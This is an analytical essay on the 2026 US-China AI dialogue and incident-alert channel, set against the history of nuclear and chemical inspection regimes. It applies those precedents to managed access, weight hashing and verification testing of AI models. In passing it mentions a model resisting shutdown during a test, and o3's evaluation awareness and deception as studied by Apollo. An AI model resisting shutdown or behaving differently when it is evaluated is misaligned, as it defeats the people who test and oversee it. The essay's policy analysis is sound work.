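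After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement on 26 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American statement uses the administration's term "super intelligence" but is otherwise much the same. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

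Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only that the two governments recognise they share some vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. Earlier hotlines are a less encouraging precedent. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### What Beijing wanted from the next round

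The fullest Chinese description of Beijing's aims is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, but it is not a formal government position. It lists three possible subjects for the November talks. The two countries could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could set rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. They could also give more countries a voice in governing AI.

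None of these would let a foreigner examine a model, but the proposal on incidents would create a much firmer duty than the September agreement did. 王 writes that the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China wants the two sides to define the threshold together.

Both governments were asking for more than they clearly require at home. Washington proposed the alerts, but no federal AI law requires developers to report incidents to the government, so it might learn of one from news reports. Yuyuan Tantian wants deadlines and consequences, but China's state planning agency has promised only to encourage developers to report AI incidents voluntarily. China's Cybersecurity Law does require companies to report security breaches, but that requirement might not cover a model that resisted shutdown during a test.

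The two governments agreed on a channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, although on a strict reading of the consistency claim neither side's proposal should have been credible. This is only modest evidence against the claim, because they agreed to set up the channel but left the duties for later. Hypocrisy may become a problem when they try to write down who must report what.

### What happened in November 2026

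On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to putting pre-deployment testing on the agenda. However, Bessent was referring to sharing methods and did not mention letting either side test the other's models.

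The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not include that agreement, but reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and should keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on minimum guardrails, but neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's supports it.

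It is less clear whether the promised dialogue took place. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or published anything from one. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin ran an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or treated the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. There is no public sign that they exchanged the testing practices Bessent had mentioned.

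Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had also not yet said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Whether either side has sought access

Neither government is known to have offered or requested access to a model in these talks. A private request is possible, since officials have published only short statements. But the subjects they have named, from incident alerts to human control of weapons, don't require either country to examine the other's models.

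If the upper-limit claim is right, neither government would offer more access than it has itself. Neither did, but they also didn't offer access they do have, such as an account on a released chatbot or a copy of a model that CAISI had already tested. The talks are therefore a poor test of the claim. The incident alerts count slightly against it, since Washington offered to share information that no federal AI law requires developers to give the government.

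The head-start claim is somewhat better supported, because Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to begin by exchanging testing methods, which are the easiest thing to pass on. An actual exchange would be stronger evidence.

If the consistency claim is right, Washington would have avoided demanding compulsory testing in China, and Beijing would have avoided demanding hacking tests in the United States. As far as outsiders can tell, both did. But someone who rejected all three claims would have predicted the same thing just from the two governments' distrust of each other. Trump's attitude is also enough to explain American restraint. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, so he had little reason to demand a testing regime that Beijing might ask him to match.

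Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This topic would test the consistency claim much better than anything the governments have discussed so far. American negotiators would have to discuss duties that Congress has not imposed, and Chinese negotiators would have to decide whether to use that as a reason to refuse. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

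## What nuclear and chemical inspection show

The AI talks are too recent to test the three claims well, but nuclear and chemical inspection have a much longer record. Soviet military sites, civil nuclear plants and chemical factories each allow a comparison between what a state could see at home and what it let foreigners see.

### The Soviet reversal

The Soviet state owned the country's factories, set their production targets and kept security officers in the important ones. Even so, it resisted on-site inspection for about forty years, usually calling it espionage. In talks on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States and Britain still wanted seven in April 1963. The treaty the three countries signed that August left out underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and Moscow withdrew its offer.

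Moscow opened civilian sites first. In February 1985, a month before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, it concluded an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. The agreement covered only some power stations and research reactors, from a list that Moscow drew up itself (von Baeckmann, *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, 1988).

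The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), which the Soviet Union and 34 other states adopted on 19 September, required 42 days' notice of large military exercises in Europe. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours but could keep them out of sensitive installations. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, found that states generally followed the rules in the first 18 inspections, despite occasional rumours that some had neglected the spirit of the rules.

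The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, went much further. Both countries had to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XI let each country inspect the other's declared missile sites at short notice and keep inspectors at the gates of one factory for up to 13 years. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched one in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules.

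Moscow controlled its industry about as tightly in 1984 as in 1987, so that control can't explain the change. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the Stockholm decision to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet negotiator at the conference. The three overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience and gave his negotiators more freedom than his predecessor had. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was not decisive.

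Gorbachev also used the military's own proposals against it. In January 1986 he announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, based on a draft that the chief of the general staff had helped write. According to the National Security Archive, a former Gorbachev aide thought this had "trapped" the military into supporting very deep cuts. Soviet diplomacy didn't change much at first, but in August the same chief of staff announced in Stockholm that Moscow would accept inspections. In Putnam's terms, Gorbachev had won ratification from the institution most likely to block it.

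The Soviet case is consistent with the claim that a government's own access sets an upper limit on what it can offer, since Moscow never offered more access than it had itself. But the limit was too high to help predict what Moscow would offer. A Western analyst who knew everything about the Soviet state's access to its factories would have made the same forecast in 1963 and 1986, even though Moscow's offers differed between those years.

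The head-start claim has less support. For decades, the Soviet government's nearly complete access at home made it no easier for foreigners to get in, because the same system produced both the control and the secrecy. Control may have helped once Soviet leaders had decided to allow inspections, since inspections under the INF Treaty began in July 1988, a month after it took effect. But Hercules, a private company, opened its Utah plant to Soviet inspectors just as promptly. Hercules was a defence contractor and unlikely to defy its main customer, the US government, so the comparison doesn't show that every private company would have been as cooperative.

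The consistency claim needs some revision. Washington had demanded strict inspections for years, when it could assume that Moscow would refuse. Once Moscow started to agree, American officials had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into their own plants. Time reported in 1987 that American negotiators had eased their demands, a major reversal for Reagan. Officials said that a complete ban on the missiles would be easier to check, but intelligence agencies and defence companies were also worried about their secrets. The Pentagon already had extensive access to its contractors' missile plants, but Washington limited its demands to what it would let a foreign inspector see, which may be far less than it requires companies to show their own government.

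### Johnson's pledge and the voluntary nuclear agreements

In the nuclear field, "safeguards" are the accounting and inspections used to check whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them of every member except the five it allows to keep nuclear weapons. As diplomats drafted the treaty in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors would interrupt work at their plants and learn trade secrets, while their American competitors would not be inspected.

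President Johnson answered them on 2 December 1967. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself, and promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, says the two offers were instrumental in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the treaty.

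The United States took 13 years to carry out the promise. It signed an agreement with the IAEA on 18 November 1977. The Senate approved the agreement unanimously in July 1980, and it took effect that December. Some of the delay was intentional, because Johnson had offered to accept inspections only once other countries were under them. Article 1 of the agreement contains his national security exclusion. The United States decides which facilities go on the list of those open to inspection, and it can remove one that becomes associated with activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA then chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect.

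The first list had more than 200 facilities, and the IAEA initially selected two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. The IAEA had little money for more. The United States and Britain had about as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states combined, so inspecting everything would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. According to von Baeckmann, its inspectors spent about 900 working days in the nuclear-weapon states in 1986 and about 7,400 in other countries, so the nuclear-weapon states received roughly 11% of the effort.

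Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, points out that the IAEA learns very little from an extra inspection in a country that already has the bomb, because the country can make weapons somewhere else. Few governments wanted to pay for inspections covering all the nuclear material in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and in India, Pakistan and Israel. A 1996 estimate put that work at 35,000 inspection days a year, more than four times what the IAEA then needed for its inspections worldwide.

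China made its own offer in September 1985, surprising delegates at the IAEA's annual conference. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the Chinese delegate promised access to "some" civilian installations without naming them. China signed its agreement on 20 September 1988, and the agreement took effect a year later. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the facilities under safeguards in 2022 were one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China, and one storage facility in the United States. Hibbs explains that Russia supplied China with two enrichment plants and that the IAEA inspects one of them because Russia's contract required it.

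Domestic regulators could see much more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors and stations inspectors at them. The Chinese state owns the country's nuclear industry and has had a nuclear safety regulator since 1984. By 2022 China had more than 50 operating reactors, and its own officials could enter all of them.

Neither government came close to offering foreigners more access than it had itself, so the upper-limit claim again holds but isn't much help. Washington offered a much longer list than Beijing, even though private companies own most American reactors. If control over industry predicted the size of an offer, Beijing's would have been larger.

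The American agreement gives the head-start claim some support. The NRC oversees IAEA safeguards at the plants it licenses, and federal regulations require the companies to comply. Washington was able to attach the foreign inspectors' rights to a licence that every reactor operator already needed. The CAC's filing number could play the same role for a foreign tester's rights, but CAISI has nothing similar.

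Johnson's pledge is the best evidence for the consistency claim, because he made it to answer a charge of hypocrisy, and it worked. Washington was still concerned about that charge decades later. The U.S. Code describes American acceptance of a later agreement with broader inspections as "completely voluntary", and says one purpose was to open American civil nuclear activities to the same inspections as in non-nuclear states. The other countries kept to the treaty even though few inspections took place in the United States. A demand may therefore succeed with only a visible gesture of consistency, especially if the gesture removes a particular commercial complaint.

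### The chemical treaty and its American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows international inspections of ordinary factories, because many civilian chemicals can also be used to make poison gas. The United States ratified it on 25 April 1997, according to the Commerce Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. A routine inspection checks a company's declarations about the chemicals it makes or uses. A challenge inspection investigates another member's suspicion and can take place anywhere in the accused country.

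In 1997, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already inspected American chemical plants for pollution, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected them for dangers to workers. But neither agency could require a company to admit a foreign inspector looking for nerve agents. Congress created that requirement in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which became law on 21 October 1998, 18 months after the United States ratified the convention. The act lets the government require companies to submit declarations and admit inspectors, and makes it illegal to obstruct an authorised inspection.

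Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant. They must show, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the site was chosen according to the rules, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly. At most types of plant, the judge need not issue it if the site has already had more than one routine inspection that calendar year.

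If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the American government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. That could be a serious obstacle, because a foreign government asks for a challenge inspection to find out whether a suspicion is true, and its evidence might not satisfy an American judge.

Under the law, inspections also generally may not cover research data, prices or personnel records unless the treaty requires it. Inspectors may take samples but may not send them to a laboratory outside the United States. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the treaty called such provisions "treaty-breaking" and lobbied Congress to change them. Their objection was reasonable, because the convention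 lets a country protect its secrets during a challenge inspection but gives it no general right to refuse one.

Companies got some protection in return. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the American government for compensation. Once the company presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The law also requires sanctions of at least ten years against a foreign inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable. An AI developer might be more willing to admit foreign testers on similar terms, though compensation would not undo the theft of a frontier model.

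The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany the chemical weapons inspectors and bars anyone from the EPA or OSHA from joining them. Companies could then admit the inspectors without worrying that the visit would lead to a pollution fine. This counts against the head-start claim, because Congress deliberately set up foreign access separately from domestic regulators' access. A Chinese AI company might likewise be less open with foreign testers if the CAC's reviewers sat beside them, looking for political errors.

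American companies' declarations were due in July 1997, but the Commerce Department did not issue the necessary regulations until 30 December 1999. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants that year but moved some of those inspections to other countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reports that this caused resentment because other members' industries were getting more inspections than the American one.

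The strict upper-limit claim fails here, because the United States promised foreigners access that it did not yet have adequate domestic power to provide, and created that power later. The delay does fit the weaker version, under which a rival should count less on an offer that goes far beyond the access a government has actually used. For more than two years, other countries were subject to obligations that the United States was not yet meeting.

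The same delay weakens the consistency claim, because other members kept accepting inspections while complaining that the United States was late. They had their own reasons to stay in the treaty, and an AI agreement between only two countries would be more fragile. If Washington were two years late in admitting Chinese testers, Beijing could suspend its side of the agreement.

### How managed access works

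Managed access lets inspectors check a particular suspicion without seeing everything else at the site. It became important partly because the United States changed its position in the chemical weapons talks. In 1984 it proposed challenge inspections almost anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and the United States later retreated to a version that gave the host country more protection.

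The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the treaty's rules for inspections that one country requests of another. The accused country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at its border. After they arrive, it has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and log the vehicles that leave. No inspector may be a citizen of either country.

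Once inside the site, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host can remove confidential papers, cover equipment with a shroud and log off its computers. It can limit a chemical analysis to checking whether the banned substances or their traces are present, so that the instrument doesn't reveal the recipe for a legal product. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. It might lift part of the shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

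The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter. If one of a site's 40 buildings contains a secret laboratory and the inspectors may enter eight, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If two buildings contain laboratories, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 36%. The host doesn't know in advance which buildings the inspectors will choose, so even a modest sample may deter cheating, though finding nothing in eight buildings proves little about the other 32.

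Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods. Article 8(c) of the American agreement with the IAEA lets the United States keep sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them without taking copies. At a British enrichment plant, the IAEA developed a "yes/no" measurement that showed whether the pipes contained highly enriched uranium.

In the chemical convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, the most ambitious part of this system. The procedure may have deterred cheating, but it has no record of settling a serious accusation between rivals.

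### Managed access for an AI model

Most of these measures have a rough counterpart in AI testing.

| In a chemical plant | With an AI model | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host covers sensitive equipment | Testers question the model without receiving its weights | A rival could use enough answers to train its own model |
| An instrument shows only whether banned chemicals are present | A computer shows only whether the model passed a test | Whoever controls the computer could fake the result |
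| Inspectors choose a sample of buildings | Testers choose which listed models to examine | The developer could leave its best model off the list |
| Sensitive documents stay on site | Testers read training records at the developer's office | They will remember some of what they read |

Examiners can therefore test a model without being given it, at least for some purposes. To find out whether it can break into a test network, they don't need its weights or an explanation of how the developer trained it. They might receive only a pass or a fail from a computer that both sides trust. The data centre on neutral ground that Harack, Trager and colleagues propose would be one way to do this.

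But some tests need more than pass-or-fail results from ordinary questioning. Apollo had to edit o3's reasoning text to measure the effect of evaluation awareness, which ordinary questioning would have missed. Examiners could run such experiments through a controlled interface, but every extra tool would give them another possible way to extract trade secrets. At a chemical plant, inspectors can still take a meaningful sample from the floor when a control panel is covered, but the internal activity that an AI developer most wants to hide may also be the best evidence of a model's deception.

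### What AI changes

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting for uranium. They start with the amount at a plant, add what arrives, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they find. An unexplained shortfall may mean that someone has diverted material. This method doesn't work for an AI model, because a company can send a copy to another site and still have the original.

A model file with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The 108 hours in the chemical treaty would be ample time to move the file and erase the original. Chemical inspectors can look for residues on walls and in soil, but a carefully erased model may leave no such trace. Inspectors looking for a model would have to monitor network cables as well as gates.

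Copying is also a greater risk for the host of an AI test than for the host of a nuclear inspection. A tester who steals a model's weights has the whole product, whereas an inspector who visits a reactor may learn only something about its design. This makes the Soviet and American missile inspections a less reassuring precedent than they first appear, even though those inspectors came from the rival government, as AI testers might.

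Treaties are also slow compared with AI development. The IAEA chose its first American plants in early 1981 and spent about a year negotiating the detailed rules for each. That delay was tolerable for a reactor with decades of operation ahead, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so an agreement that specified a particular model would be out of date before anyone had ratified it. The IAEA inspected the plants provisionally while negotiations continued, which would be sensible for AI too. Governments could agree on a general procedure and apply it to each new model.

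The two governments would still need to agree on what testers should look for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous substances that instruments can detect. There is no comparable list of forbidden AI abilities, and two honest teams could test the same model weights and reach different conclusions.

Private ownership is only a modest difference, because the chemical treaty already covers thousands of private companies. The 1998 law shows how a democracy can compel them to admit foreign inspectors while letting them insist on a warrant. An American AI law could copy much of it, but would probably also copy the exclusion for research data and the president's right to refuse inspections. With frontier models, those two exceptions might cover almost everything a rival wanted to see.

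Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate that AI companies lack. According to the Commerce Department, the convention required members to stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside it after April 2000. American manufacturers could have lost export markets if the United States had not joined, and their main trade association supported ratification. No agreement penalises an AI developer for operating in a country that refuses inspection.

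Johnson's national security exclusion would be even harder to apply to AI. Power stations and bomb factories are usually in different places, so he could open the first to inspectors and keep the second closed. But the same AI model may write office software for a bank and plan operations for an army, and Trump's memorandum of June 2026 promotes wide use of the most advanced models in national security work. An AI agreement that excluded every model "with direct national security significance" might therefore exclude all of the most advanced American models.

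One new technique, hashing a model's weights, has no good nuclear or chemical equivalent. Before a test, a developer could give the other side a hash of the model, a short digital fingerprint computed from the file of weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the model from it. Inspectors with access to the developer's servers could later check that the public was using the same model they had tested, without taking the weights away.

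The hash would not reveal whether the company had a better model elsewhere. Nuclear and chemical inspectors face a similar problem with secret sites, but a hidden enrichment plant needs special equipment, and a chemical arsenal needs storage space. The nearest AI equivalents are advanced chips and the electricity to run them. These may reveal the training of a very large model, which occupies a data centre for months. Inspectors would find it much harder to notice a finished model on a few of the thousands of machines a company uses for ordinary business.
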